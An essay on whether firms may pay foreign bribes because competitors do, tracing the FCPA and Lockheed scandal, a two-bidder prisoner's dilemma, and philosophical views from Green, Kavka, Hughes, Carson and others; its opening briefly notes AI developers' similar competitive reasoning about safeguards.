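# Paying bribes because competitors bribe: the level-playing-field argument and what it implies for AI safety standards

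## The argument and the laws it was aimed at

Foreign bribery means offering or giving an undue advantage to another country's public official to win or keep business. The United States made it a crime in 1977, and most of the other large exporting countries followed about two decades later. Companies have objected to such laws from the start, usually by arguing that their competitors pay bribes, so a firm that refuses only hands the contract to somebody less scrupulous. The general form of this level-playing-field argument is that a rule which binds one competitor and not another is unfair or pointless, so the bound competitor may break it or legislators must change it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently used similar reasoning about safety, and some reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them.

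### What counts as foreign bribery, and whom it touches

The standard legal definition of foreign bribery comes from the *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), a treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries. Article 1 makes it an offence to intentionally offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign public official so that the official will do something, or not do something, in the course of official duties. The payer must be trying to win or keep business, or to gain some other improper advantage in conducting it. A firm that offers a bribe and loses the bid has still committed the offence, and bribes paid through an agent also count. Foreign public officials include judges, legislators, employees of state-owned companies and the staff of international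 organisations, but not the purchasing manager of a private firm.

Elmer Staats, who as Comptroller General ran the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, sorted American firms' payments by motive in *New Lockheed Policy to Prevent Questionable Foreign Marketing Practices* (Staats, 1977). He listed petty "grease" payments to speed up favourable action, payments to gain an advantage over competing firms, and payments that corrupt officials extorted. An official who extorts a payment threatens to wrong the payer, for example by closing a plant that has all its permits. An official who sells a contract offers an advantage to which the payer has no right. The level-playing-field argument is mainly about payments for such advantages.

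Four parties have a stake in a bribe paid to win a contract: the payer, the official, the public the official serves, and the losing bidder. Time's *The Big Payoff* recounts a case from the 1960s that involved all four. The West German arms maker Heckler & Koch paid $200,000 to the committee of Colombian officers who approved a new army rifle, and a Belgian competitor lost the contract. The soldiers who got the rifles found them hard to maintain and not very efficient. When companies complain about an uneven field, they are talking about the payer and the losing bidder, and it is easy to forget the official and the public.

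### Lockheed, the SEC and the Act of 1977

The American law was an unplanned result of Watergate. In 1973 the special prosecutor charged several corporations with making illegal contributions to American political campaigns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, then looked into how the firms had hidden the money. The SEC's *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976) reports that the agency's staff found falsified books and secret "slush funds", and that some of the cash had gone to foreign officials. Bribing a foreign official did not generally break American law then, as Time pointed out in its coverage of Lockheed, but hiding the bribe in the company's accounts did, which put the SEC at the centre of the scandal.

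The SEC could not investigate every company, so it invited them to investigate themselves through a voluntary disclosure programme. A participating firm had to appoint people who had no part in the payments to examine the previous five years. Its board had to issue a policy on such payments, normally one that ended them. The firm also had to file a final report of the material facts and give the SEC's enforcement staff access to the underlying documents. The SEC warned that taking part made an enforcement action less likely but did not rule one out, so the programme was not a true amnesty, though later writers sometimes call it one.

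Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor, came to represent the scandal. According to Staats, it disclosed in July 1975 that it had paid about $147 million to foreign sales consultants since January 1970, and its officials knew or suspected that about $24 million of this had reached foreign officials and political organisations. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, says that government officials received over $100 million. The lower figure looks safer because it comes from Lockheed's own disclosure, as reported by Congress's auditor, and the higher one may include agents' commissions. The Harvard Crimson's *Bribery Overseas* (1975) reported that one Saudi agent, Adnan Khashoggi, had received $106 million in five years. Brewster names Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands and Kakuei Tanaka, the Japanese prime minister, among the recipients. The scandal was worse for Lockheed because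 it had needed federal support to avoid bankruptcy.

Histories of the period usually say that over 400 companies confessed to paying over $300 million. Both figures appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report* (1977) on the bill, which adds that more than 117 of the firms ranked in the top Fortune 500 industries. Other counts from the same months differ a good deal:

- The SEC had disclosures from 95 companies in May 1976.
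- Staats (1977), in *Summary of Actions Being Taken in the United States*, gave more than 350 by April 1977.
- The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report* (1977) has over 300.
- In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unlawful Corporate Payments Act of 1977* (1977), the record of hearings in April, the chairman, Bob Eckhardt, spoke of about 200 firms and, again, of more than $300 million.

The figures vary partly because more firms came forward over time. But the same total is given for 200 companies in one place and 400 in another, so it is best read as a rough estimate. Of the first 95 firms on the list, only 54 reported payments to foreign officials. Others reported domestic contributions, unusual sales commissions or currency violations, and a few filed only to restate a policy against such practices.

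Brewster finds that the congressional hearings focused more on the Cold War than on morality, because secret deals between American corporations and foreign leaders had embarrassed friendly governments and made capitalism look corrupt. President Ford's administration proposed only that firms report their payments. Jimmy Carter, his election opponent, objected that this would permit bribery as long as companies reported it. Congress instead passed Senator William Proxmire's bill to make the payments a crime. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Landmark Corporate Governance Reforms*, the vote in December 1977 was unanimous, and the penalties were $1 million for a convicted firm and smaller fines and jail for its officers. The new law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), also required companies with registered shares to keep accurate books, but it did not ban grease payments.

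Koehler (2012), in *The Story of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, calls the Act the first law in the world to govern how a country's businesses deal with foreign officials in foreign markets. No other country had a comparable law for two decades. Germany and Britain, among others, did not prohibit foreign bribery and let companies deduct bribes from their taxable income. An American exporter could therefore face prison for a payment that a German competitor could deduct.

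The OECD Convention of 1997, the result of a long American campaign, requires its parties to make foreign bribery a crime under their own law. It covers those who pay bribes, not the officials who take them. In *The OECD Convention on Bribery*, Pieth (2014) counted forty parties, including all 34 countries then in the OECD.

### The argument in five premises

Daniel Haughton, Lockheed's chairman, made the argument at a Senate hearing in September 1975: "Unless everybody plays by the same rules, it's necessary if you're going to win." Necessity as a legal defence is much narrower than this. The argument depends on five premises.

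1. Rivals pay bribes for contracts that the firm also wants, and no law that they fear stops them.
2. A firm that refuses to pay loses some of those contracts.
3. When the firm refuses, a rival pays the official instead, so the refusal prevents no corruption.
4. It is unfair to hold one competitor to a costly rule while others go free.
5. It is pointless to hold anyone to a rule if compliance changes only who does the forbidden thing.

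The first three premises are claims of fact and the last two are value judgments. Together they make up two arguments that people tend to treat as one. The complaint that the rule is unfair rests on premises 1, 2 and 4. The complaint that refusing is pointless, often called the replacement argument, rests on 1, 3 and 5. Suppose a firm refuses to pay and loses the contract, and its rival then finds that it can win without paying because nobody is left to outbid. The firm can still say the rule was unfair, because it bore a cost that its rival escaped, but it cannot say that refusing achieved nothing, because no bribe was paid.

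Companies offered little evidence at the time that their competitors paid bribes. When Senator Joseph Biden pressed Haughton for evidence about Lockheed's foreign competitors, he could offer only "gossip" and a French newspaper article, according to The Harvard Crimson. Carl Kotchian, also of Lockheed, did cite a specific case. He told senators that the company had lost a Dutch contract to a French firm which, in his opinion, had paid more rather than built the better plane. Time reports that he gave this as one reason Lockheed spent some $2 million to win a contract in Italy. His explanation for the loss was an interested party's guess, though it may have been right.

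However, nineteen of the companies that reported to the SEC stated that stopping the payments would have no material effect on their revenues or business. These companies also had a motive for saying so, since they were writing for their shareholders and would hardly want to admit that sales depended on bribes. The Commission conceded that it could not tell how much business the payments had brought in. Staats gave premise 3 some cautious support. He doubted that Lockheed's reforms alone would end the practice in countries where paying officials was customary, and he suggested agreements between governments.

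As usually told, Premise 1 also rests on an unstated assumption that the rivals are foreign and so out of reach of American law. But Eckhardt told his subcommittee that companies had made a substantial number of the payments to beat other American firms. According to the press report *C.I.A. Said to Have Known in '50's of Lockheed Bribes*, for example, Lockheed spent an estimated $1.5 million to take a Japanese fighter contract away from Grumman, another American manufacturer. A purely American law already binds both sides competing for a contract like that one.

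### Four conclusions that people draw

Even if all five premises are true, they do not settle what anyone should do, and people have drawn at least four different conclusions from them.

One view is that matching, or doing what a rival does because the rival does it, is permissible. A firm that pays bribes in a market where its competitors pay them would then do nothing wrong. Many managers held a similar view. In a July 1975 survey cited by the SEC, nearly half of American business executives saw nothing wrong with paying foreign officials to attract or keep contracts. Core Laboratories told the SEC that it would continue making questionable commission payments where refusing would hurt its operations in a country and it had no reasonable alternative.

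A more modest conclusion is that matching competitors' bribes is wrong but less blameworthy. The firm should have refused, but it acted under pressure it did not create, which counts in its favour when others judge or punish it. In practice, this differs from outright permission because a firm with an excuse still has something to answer for and a reason to stop.

The remaining two conclusions concern the law rather than the conduct of the individual firm. Binding rivals means extending the stricter rule to competitors. Brewster recounts that General Electric, among others, lobbied for a treaty on these grounds. Relaxing the rule means weakening it, or its enforcement, for the firms it already covers. Other companies wanted Congress to repeal the FCPA. President Trump's February 2025 order, which paused new enforcement of the Act, is another example.

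A person can accept one of these without accepting the rest. For example, someone can campaign for a treaty and still think that a firm which pays bribes in the meantime deserves prison. The two legal remedies are opposites, although both answer the same complaint, because the field is level whether every firm bribes or none does. Fairness between competitors is therefore no reason to prefer one outcome to the other. That choice needs a different reason, which a small example can help show.

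### Two bidders and one contract

Two firms, A and B, are bidding for a contract that will bring the winner $10 million in profit. Their bids are equally good. An official will steer the contract to a firm that agrees to pay a $2 million bribe if it wins. If neither firm agrees, or if both do, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the firms' expected gains in millions of dollars, with A's first.

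| | B refuses | B bribes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A bribes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

With no law in force, each firm does better by bribing, whatever the other does. If B refuses, A gets 8 by bribing and 5 by refusing; if B bribes, A gets 4 by bribing and nothing by refusing. So both bribe and each expects 4, though each would get 5 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

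If bribery is punished, a calculating firm weighs its gain from bribing against the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If its rival is clean, the firm earns $8 million by bribing instead of $5 million, so an expected penalty above $3 million makes bribing not worthwhile. If its rival bribes, the firm earns $4 million by bribing instead of nothing, so the expected penalty has to exceed $4 million. When both firms face an expected penalty above $4 million, each does best by refusing to bribe whatever the other does, and each earns $5 million.

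In the band between 3 and 4, a firm does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is bribing or refusing, so a manager in that band who says "we pay only because they pay" is telling the truth.

These thresholds assume that the penalty falls on any firm that offers a bribe, as under the Convention. If the law punished only bribers who won, a firm facing a bribing rival would run half the risk, and the expected penalty for a winning briber would have to exceed $8 million. The sums also show how mild the original FCPA fine was beside a contract of this size. If the chance of being caught and convicted is one in ten, the punishment has to be worth more than $40 million, and the fine for a firm in 1977 was $1 million. (Jail for managers is another matter, and harder to put in the table.)

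Now suppose that only A's country has the law, with an expected penalty of $5 million. If B bribes, A can refuse and get 0, or bribe and get 4 minus 5, a loss of 1, so A refuses. B faces no penalty, so it bribes and collects 8. Compared with having no law, A is worse off by 4 and B is better off by 4, while the official still receives $2 million. Both complaints hold in this example, since the law is unfair to A and has prevented no bribe.

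In the example, relaxing the rule brings A back up to 4, while binding B as well by treaty brings A to 5, so A has a selfish reason to prefer the treaty. But A's legislature can relax the rule on its own, whereas the treaty needs the consent of B's government, whose firm would drop from 8 to 5.

Several of the assumptions behind these numbers are open to doubt. The example assumes premises 1 to 3, since the bribe always decides the outcome and B always pays it. It also fixes the price of the bribe, though an official with two willing payers could make them bid against each other for most of the $10 million, and the two 4s in the corner of the table would then fall towards zero. Finally, it treats the bribe as an offer that A is free to decline. But Bob Dorsey, a former chairman of Gulf Oil, testified that a law against such payments would have helped his company refuse the South Korean government's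 demands for political contributions. If he was right, a rule that binds only one firm can benefit that firm, which the table doesn't allow for.

The example's largest omission is the harm to the public. Its bidders are equally good, so the country gets the same road or aircraft whoever wins. In practice, as Eckhardt told his subcommittee, bribes direct business to companies too inefficient to win on price, quality or service. Even between equals, the winner may pad the price to recover the bribe. If a corrupt award costs the public $6 million, that loss belongs in every cell of the table except the one where both firms refuse. It therefore occurs even when both firms bribe and neither has a grievance against the other. The amount is the same whether A's country has a law of its own or no country has one. By Brewster's account, legislators in the 1970s said little about this kind of harm.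 Twenty years later, the preamble to the Convention named damage to good governance and economic development alongside distorted competition.

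## The case that matching a rival's bribe can be permissible

Philosophers who think a firm may sometimes match a rival's bribe accept that they must address this harm to the public, so they defend matching only under certain conditions. The ethicist Ronald Green drew up the most careful list of conditions. In *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (Green, 1991), he asked when a common but undesirable practice becomes permissible for someone tempted to join in.

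He meant his test to justify paying, not just to excuse it, so a firm that passes does nothing wrong by paying.

### Rules that other people do not keep

The idea is already in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which argues that conscience always obliges people to want moral rules kept, but that they must act on those rules only where they have some assurance that others will too. Someone who followed the rules when others did not would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, point out that Hobbes had in mind threats to a person's vital interests, meaning survival and whatever makes a life worth living. On their reading, nobody may break a rule just to avoid looking like a sucker.

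Kurt Baier, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, gave a different reason in a passage that Green quotes. He says the only point of refraining from such conduct is to prevent its bad consequences, so if other people will bring these about anyway, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". But he also held that people must refrain if their group's morality, custom or law already forbids the conduct. That exception would rule out most bribes, since nearly every country outlaws bribing its own officials.

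Hobbes asked how compliance harms the person who complies, and Baier asked whether it achieves anything. The level-playing-field argument consists of the same two complaints, that the rule is unfair and that refusing to bribe is pointless. Green's test requires a firm to show that both complaints are justified.

### Green's five conditions

The test is for someone who is deciding whether to join in a practice that is already widespread. The conditions are:

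1. Refraining would unavoidably cause you serious harm.
2. Joining in would not cause significantly more harm to others.
3. Joining in would not lead others to do things that are equally bad or worse.
4. Refraining would not lead others to refrain.
5. Refraining would unavoidably lead others to act in a more harmful way.

Someone who meets the first four may join in. The fifth is the one that can turn this permission into a duty, because in that situation staying out leaves the victims worse off. (In a note, Green adds a qualification: harm to oneself can sometimes create a duty as well, if other people in the firm or community would suffer with the person who refuses.)

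The word "unavoidably" makes the test much harder to pass, because it requires a reasonable and impartial comparison of the alternatives. A firm meets the first condition if every alternative leads to bankruptcy, but not if it could make up the loss by finding other customers.

A firm must also assess the last three conditions as though everyone knew what it was doing. This matters a lot for bribery because people bribe in secret. A secret payment sets no example, so a firm could otherwise meet the third condition simply by being discreet. Green therefore requires the firm to treat its payment as a public rule, such as "any company in our position may pay", and to consider how competitors and officials would behave if they knew of that rule. The concern is realistic because rumours of bribes do spread, and Carl Kotchian of Lockheed gave a French firm's supposed payment in the Netherlands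 as one reason for paying in Italy. Green criticises the philosopher Jonathan Glover for omitting this requirement and finds Baier unclear about it.

Green calls the fifth condition the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe during the Holocaust. Council members often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise take direct control and make their people suffer even more. Green thinks the moral logic of this argument is valid, but notes that its factual claim usually turned out to be wrong.

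The fifth condition seems to imply that when a murderer offers to spare twenty people if a bystander kills one, the bystander has a duty to kill. Green, who takes the example from Bernard Williams, replies that nobody can apply this condition without the two about influencing others. Giving in would invite more people to make such threats. Something similar can happen with bribery, since an official who finds that companies pay whenever he threatens to hire somebody worse has a reason to keep making the threat.

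### From a delay to ruin

Green applies the conditions to a company that faces a demand for a bribe, varying the company's size and how much it stands to lose. In one version the company is a multinational and refusing means a delay. A large company can usually absorb the cost of a delay, so the first condition isn't met. A multinational is also likely to have trouble meeting the conditions about influence, because smaller firms notice what it does and its refusal might encourage some of them to refuse. Green adds two prudential reasons against paying. Refusing helps protect the firm from further extortion in the same country, and paying may damage its policies and standing at home.

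At the other extreme, a small partnership faces ruin if it refuses to pay. The harm is serious, and it is unavoidable if the partners have no other way to stay in business. A firm that small also has little influence on whether others bribe. This is the only version that clearly passes, but the second condition still applies, so the partners could not use the argument to justify paying an inspector to overlook a cracked dam.

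Most complaints about competitors' bribes come from firms somewhere in between, which would lose a valuable contract but survive. In the example of the two bidders, firm A gives up an expected $4 million by refusing when B bribes. That loss might bankrupt a small engineering partnership but would barely affect a large aircraft maker. Lockheed's chairman told senators that bribes were necessary to win, but failing to win a contract is a lesser harm than the first condition requires, because a firm can lose a contract without being ruined. Lockheed could make a better case than most large companies because it had needed federal support to avoid bankruptcy. It would still have had to show that its refusal would not influence anyone else.

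Green holds that a firm that may join in a bad practice, as the partnership may, still has a duty to work against it, for example by supporting a trade association's campaign or a treaty. Without this duty, a firm could go on paying bribes for decades and describe each one as an exception. Silver and Garofalo report a stricter proposal from Joseph Heath, another business ethicist, under which a corporation has an excuse only if it has already lobbied for a system that would have kept it from acting wrongly. Heath's version has the practical advantage that other people can check whether a firm has met the condition, since lobbying before the bribe leaves a record.

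### Infant formula and beer

Two of Green's other cases show how much the remaining conditions limit the argument. The first is about manufacturers that promoted infant formula in poor countries, where many mothers had no clean water to mix it with and could not afford to use enough of it. Babies who would have been safer on breast milk became ill, and some died. A manufacturer could truthfully say that if it stopped promoting formula, competitors would take its customers. For Green, the harm to others is so grave that a company cannot justify it by pointing to the sales it would lose.

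Judging a bribe by this test therefore requires knowing what it buys. The Colombian officers who took money from Heckler & Koch gave their soldiers a rifle that was hard to maintain. A bribe does less damage if the firm then carries out the contract well, but bidders are poor judges of whether they will, because nearly all of them think their own product is good.

In the other case, a brewery defends its conduct by saying "we are the most responsible firm". Its reasoning is that less scrupulous brewers would take its place and do more harm if it held back. This appeals to the fifth condition, which Green insists the firm must establish beyond reasonable doubt. In a criminal trial that standard protects the accused, but here the burden of proof is on the firm that wants to justify itself. The high standard seems right because the claim is convenient, almost any firm can make it, and nobody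 can observe what would have happened if the firm had held back.

A construction company might defend a bribe in the same way, by saying that at least its bridges are safe. To meet Green's standard, it would need to know that a rival would have paid the official and built a worse bridge, but a company rarely knows even that the rival would have paid.

### Competitors who stay honest

Gregory Kavka defended a more generous permission eight years before Green, in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983). He distinguishes offensive violations of a moral rule, which are meant to gain an advantage over people who keep it, from defensive violations, which protect someone from losing out to people who have broken it. Kavka thinks defensive violations are often permissible, especially when vital interests are at stake.

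Kavka's example is a manufacturer of widgets who has agreed a sale to an honest foreign government. His life's work and that of many loyal employees depend on the deal. A corrupt group then comes to power and demands bribes. The manufacturer knows that foreign competitors regularly pay bribes and would gladly take over the sale. He can't stop them, and he doesn't believe that withdrawing would make the government any less corrupt. His own country has no law against foreign bribery. Kavka concludes that paying is permissible.

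These are very favourable circumstances, and Kavka attaches four restrictions to the permission, the first two of which he takes from Hobbes:

- No effective legal authority punishes violations of the rule.
- The firm is vulnerable enough that its competitors' violations could destroy it.
- The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on its survival.
- The interests at stake outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and to people who still keep the rule, including the unfairness to the latter.

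Kavka's last restriction concerns competitors who refuse to bribe, whom the argument about unfair competition tends to overlook. A firm that matches a corrupt rival's bribes may say that the rival has no right to complain, but it also gains an advantage over the honest firms in the same market. It is now free-riding on those firms, because it enjoys the benefits of a rule that they keep and it breaks. Kavka finds this ironic, since the firm started bribing to avoid being the victim of free-riders.

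How much the honest firm loses depends on how the official awards the contract. Suppose a third bidder, C, joins the two in the earlier example and never pays bribes. If a bribe always decides the outcome, C has no chance once B has bribed, so A's bribe does C no further harm. But if bribes only improve a bidder's odds, A's bribe makes C less likely to win. C also faces two competitors who bribe, instead of one, for the next contract. Kavka warns that this process can continue until the rule no longer benefits anybody. He therefore says prominent business leaders have a special responsibility to keep to ethical standards, because other firms are more likely to copy them.

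He also discusses Lockheed's sale of TriStar passenger planes to a Japanese airline. On Kotchian's account, the case resembles the widget manufacturer's, because Lockheed's competitors accepted the system and would have paid if Lockheed had refused. But some high Japanese officials lost their positions after the bribes came to light. Kavka suggests that Lockheed might have achieved something similar by refusing and disclosing the demand early, though he leaves open whether the disclosures did much to reduce bribery in Japan. His suggestion also matters for Green's fourth condition, because a manager who only considers refusing in private may conclude too quickly that refusing would change nothing.

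### Objections to Green's test

The philosopher Richard De George replied to Green in the same issue of the journal with *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (De George, 1991). He begins by observing that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral justification for an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success, and some business people use it to claim that they may pay bribes in a country where everyone else does. He contrasts them with Abraham, who asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men could be found there, but knew better than to argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

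This is a fair description of how people treat the argument, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an exception. Green can accept this, because most appeals to competitors' conduct fail his test too. But it leaves open the unusual case that meets all the conditions. Green answered in the journal's next issue with *Everyone's Doing It* (1991).

Silver and Garofalo treat competitive pressure as an excuse at most, and argue that fewer people can claim it than Green and Kavka thought. Unlike people in Hobbes's state of nature, a manager in a modern state has a common authority for protection and support such as unemployment benefits, so the failure of a business does not normally destroy anyone's vital interests. They say that Kavka's example "implausibly inflates the notion of a vital interest" if it counts the success of the manufacturer's company as one.

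If the people in a firm have no such excuse, the firm itself might. It would have to be a moral agent, with interests that matter apart from those of its members. Silver and Garofalo are neutral on whether any corporation is like this, but they say that theorists who believe in corporate agency usually exclude small firms and partnerships. This is awkward for Green, because the small partnership is the only case of bribery that clearly passes his test. A large corporation is more plausibly an agent in its own right, but it is also less likely to be ruined by losing a single contract.

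Their objection is weaker in countries where a bankrupt partner has little to fall back on, and they concede that not every state protects its citizens' vital interests. They also allow that a person under a specific threat may be able to plead duress. Green's argument may not depend on the loss of a vital interest, since his first condition refers to serious harm, and losing one's livelihood is serious even with unemployment benefits. The disagreement is about how bad things have to get before a person may do something that is otherwise wrong, and very few bribes would meet the threshold Hobbes set.

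Kavka's manufacturer is also not subject to any law against foreign bribery, whereas exporters from the large trading countries now are. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes asks whether a business may break a law because its competitors break it and go unpunished. He agrees that the honest business suffers an injustice, but argues that it must obey one class of laws even if it fails as a result. These laws directly define who has a right to use money, land and other physical resources, and his main example is tax law.

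His argument comes from Immanuel Kant's idea that people should not act on a principle they could not consistently accept others acting on. Suppose a firm evades tax because its rivals do and it doesn't want to be a victim of their dishonesty. Members of the public are also victims of tax evasion, so by the same principle they could shoplift from the firm. No business can accept this, because every business needs other people to respect its property.

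Hughes makes an exception where obeying the law would kill people by taking away their only possible livelihood, and another where a custom has replaced the law. The exception for custom fits bribery poorly, since people following an accepted custom would have little reason to hide the payments. He also thinks that fairness or self-preservation may justify breaking laws outside the class that a business must always obey. It is doubtful whether a foreign bribery law belongs to that class, because it doesn't directly give anyone a right to money or land. His argument for obedience applies more easily to a bribe when the firm recovers the cost from the public by padding its price, because it is then taking public money to which it has no right.

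### Paying to release a contract already won

A recent defence of some bribes relies less on what competitors do. Griffiths and Crisp (2026), in *Must bribery always be unethical?*, discuss four incidents from Griffiths's career as a partner in global management consulting firms, each in a different Latin American country. They hold that consequences are one ethical consideration among several, and that enough good can sometimes justify a type of act that is normally wrong.

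In the first incident, a government minister telephoned a firm four days before proposals were due for a large project at a state-owned pension administration. He told the firm not to submit its proposal and threatened to exclude it from government work for as long as his government was in office. The firm got more than 95 percent of its revenue in that market from state-owned companies. The partners decided the minister was bluffing and submitted the proposal. They lost the project without anyone having asked them for money.

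The second involved the local subsidiary of a multinational industrial company. Someone there told Griffiths's account manager that they would get the contract if they paid a $50,000 fee, invoiced by a "market development" company. The project would have employed ten or twelve consultants for about two years. Because the customer was a private company, the payment would not have been foreign bribery under the OECD Convention.

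In the third case, the customer was a state-owned bank. Griffiths's firm was the junior member of a joint venture, and its partner told him that the client wanted three percent as a contribution to an election campaign. He declined to share the cost because his firm expelled anyone it caught doing such things, and he asked no further questions. The joint venture got the contract, and he never found out whether anyone had paid. Griffiths and Crisp call his decisions "morally acceptable and legally sound". That seems too lenient, because anti-bribery laws also cover payments through intermediaries, and a person who deliberately avoids learning about a bribe can still be guilty of it.

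The last was a recycling project for a local government. The firm had spent many unpaid hours helping the mayor and the planning director design it and obtain central funds. The day after the bids were opened, the firm learned that both men, who were from competing parties, wanted equal contributions for the coming election. The money would have had to come out of fees that were already tight.

Griffiths and Crisp argue that the usual picture of bribery does not fit the last three incidents. Normally a company pays an official for a benefit it would not otherwise get, and the community loses. Here, they say, the company had already won fairly with the best proposal, and someone on the client's side was holding up the contract. If the company paid, the community would receive the same service and the official would gain entirely at the company's expense. If it refused, the service could be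 delayed or cancelled, and between ten and twenty consultants could lose their jobs. They conclude that a company may have a strong reason to pay. If the demand amounts to extortion, the law may also treat it differently from an offer to sell a contract.

Their claim that the community loses nothing is hard to accept, even on the details they give. They say the price in the bank case included some float, an allowance for risk, which could absorb the payment. But if bidders come to expect such demands, they will raise their prices to cover them. On a $10 million contract, a three percent fee adds about $300,000, and the client pays it even if nobody ends up asking for a bribe. The community avoids this cost only if the bidder didn't expect the demand. The claim is therefore weakest where bribery is common, which is also where people are most likely to say that everyone does it.

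The campaign contributions cause a different kind of harm. Griffiths and Crisp themselves ask what happens to the officials' election opponents, and whether one payment sets a precedent for more. Voters are part of the community too, and they lose something when candidates extract campaign money from public contractors. In the recycling case, paying both parties would have treated those two candidates equally, but not anyone else who was standing.

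It is also unclear whether the firm had already won. In the second incident another contestant may still have been in the running, and by the paper's own account the contract was perhaps not quite secure. The recycling firm had helped write the plan on which it later bid, with an unwritten understanding that it would be in a strong position. It may well have had the best proposal in both cases, but a bidder is not the best judge of that. If the official could still have given the work to another firm, the payment would have bought an advantage.

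Griffiths and Crisp also give a reason to distrust this sort of calculation. They observe that nearly all consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, advise business people not to weigh up the results of individual bribes. Self-interest and self-deception would distort the answer, so most consequentialists would support a business culture in which nobody even considers bribery. A manager who followed that advice would never add up the jobs and services that a payment might save.

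Under Green's conditions, the three requests for money look more like the multinational's case than the ruined partnership's. The firms were international businesses, and they stood to miss a sales target, lose some jobs or lose a first client for a new service. Only the minister's threat put most of a firm's revenue in a market at risk, and it would have come closest to meeting the first condition if the partners had believed it.

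## The case that rivals' bribes change nothing

Green and Kavka ask how much harm a firm under pressure may do to protect itself. Other philosophers start from the official's duty to the public. A minister who awards a road contract is spending the public's money, so he owes them the bid that serves them best. A bribe pays him to choose on some other ground. On this view the public is the main victim, and it has the same complaint against a firm that bribes whether or not another bidder has also offered money.

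### What the official owes, and to whom

The philosopher Thomas Carson developed this idea in a 1985 article on bribery, extortion and the FCPA. Drake (2021) reports in *Bribery and Business* that Carson is one of several writers who define a bribe as payment for an act incompatible with the duties of the recipient's office, position or role. Some writers count payment for any improper act as bribery, while others limit it to cases where an agent acts against the person he is supposed to represent. A payment to influence the award of a public contract fits all of these definitions.

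Carson (1987), in *Bribery and implicit agreements*, argues that people who take up an office promise, openly or by implication, to carry out its duties, and that they break this promise when they accept a bribe. He concludes that taking a bribe is prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something weightier justifies it. The firm that pays has made no such promise, so its wrong needs a separate explanation. Drake suggests that a briber intends someone else to do wrong, and that intending this is generally wrong.

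Suppose a gang pays a night watchman to leave a warehouse unlocked, and another gang offers him money the same evening. The owner has a complaint against both gangs, and neither can defend itself by pointing to the other. The gangs may have no complaint against each other. Kavka relied on a similar idea when he distinguished defensive violations of a rule from offensive ones, but that distinction concerns only what competitors can claim against each other. The owner is not a competitor, and he has done nothing to lose his claim against either gang.

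The usual reply is that the bribe makes no difference to the public if a rival would have paid anyway. In the example of the two bidders, a corrupt award cost the public $6 million. If A and B will each bribe whatever the other does, each can say that its own bribe adds nothing to the loss. If the excuse works for both, the public has lost $6 million and nobody has wronged it, which is hard to believe. Someone who judges acts only by their results could accept this, and say that the firms should have refused together although neither did wrong alone. Anyone who finds that answer unsatisfying has a reason to think a bribe can wrong the public even when it does no extra harm.

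In *International Bribery* (Spahn, 2009), the lawyer Elizabeth Spahn recalls visiting a soybean factory in a remote part of China, where a guide showed her modern water treatment equipment paid for by the World Bank. An employee told her privately that the managers switched it on only for foreign visitors, to save electricity, and paid the environmental inspectors not to report this. This is one employee's account, and the bribes were domestic. But if it is accurate, the inspectors failed in their duty to the people who used the water, and those people would hardly have been less wronged if every other factory on the river had paid bribes too.

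Michael Philips, who had criticised Carson's account, did not accept that all officials have such a duty. In *Bribery, consent and prima facie duty* (1987), he replied that bribe takers break a promise in fewer cases than Carson thought, and that taking a bribe is not prima facie wrong in every context. The disagreement matters most for offices that nobody should serve faithfully, and less for an official who buys aircraft or roads with public money, because the people who supplied the money have an ordinary claim to honest service.

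### Reasons strong enough to outweigh the duty

If bribery is only prima facie wrong, a good enough reason can justify it. Salbu (2001), in *Transnational Bribery*, imagines a country in civil war whose authorities are withholding donated food to pressure dissidents. People are starving, and some officials tell corporate donors that they will quietly let the food through for a large enough bribe.

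Salbu considers two answers reasonable. Someone who follows Kant may hold that if nobody should ever pay bribes, nobody should pay this one, however good the result. Someone who judges by consequences may hold that the donor should pay, because the bribe would save lives. Salbu thinks such exceptions arise only when an official has asked for the money, and he finds it hard to imagine a business person being justified in offering a bribe that nobody had requested.

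In *Bribery*, Pritchard uses the even more extreme case of bribing a Nazi guard to let concentration camp prisoners escape. He says that enticing people to violate what they see as the duties of their position still needs a moral justification, although one is easy to find in this case.

Neither case involves a competitor, and adding one would not change the answer. The donor's justification is that people will starve without the food, which would be just as strong if no other company had ever paid a bribe in that country. A firm that pays a bribe to win an aircraft contract needs a comparably strong reason, and its rival's bribe does not provide one.

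A defender of matching can object that rivals matter indirectly, since their bribes may endanger the firm. This is true for a small firm facing ruin. But then the danger justifies the bribe, if anything does, and a firm facing the same ruin because of a fire or a bad loan would have an equally good case for bribery. Few people would accept that conclusion. Kavka could answer that the cases differ because a firm has a special claim to protect itself against other people's wrongdoing. That claim is strongest against the wrongdoers, though, and the public that pays for the contract is not among them.

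### Does the ban impose one country's morals on another?

The argument so far assumes that the official has a duty to choose impartially. If custom in his country allowed him to favour whoever gave him a present, he might break no duty by doing so, and on Carson's definition the present would not be a bribe. This cultural objection is more serious than the complaint about competitors because it would remove the wrong altogether, whereas competitors' bribes could at most excuse it.

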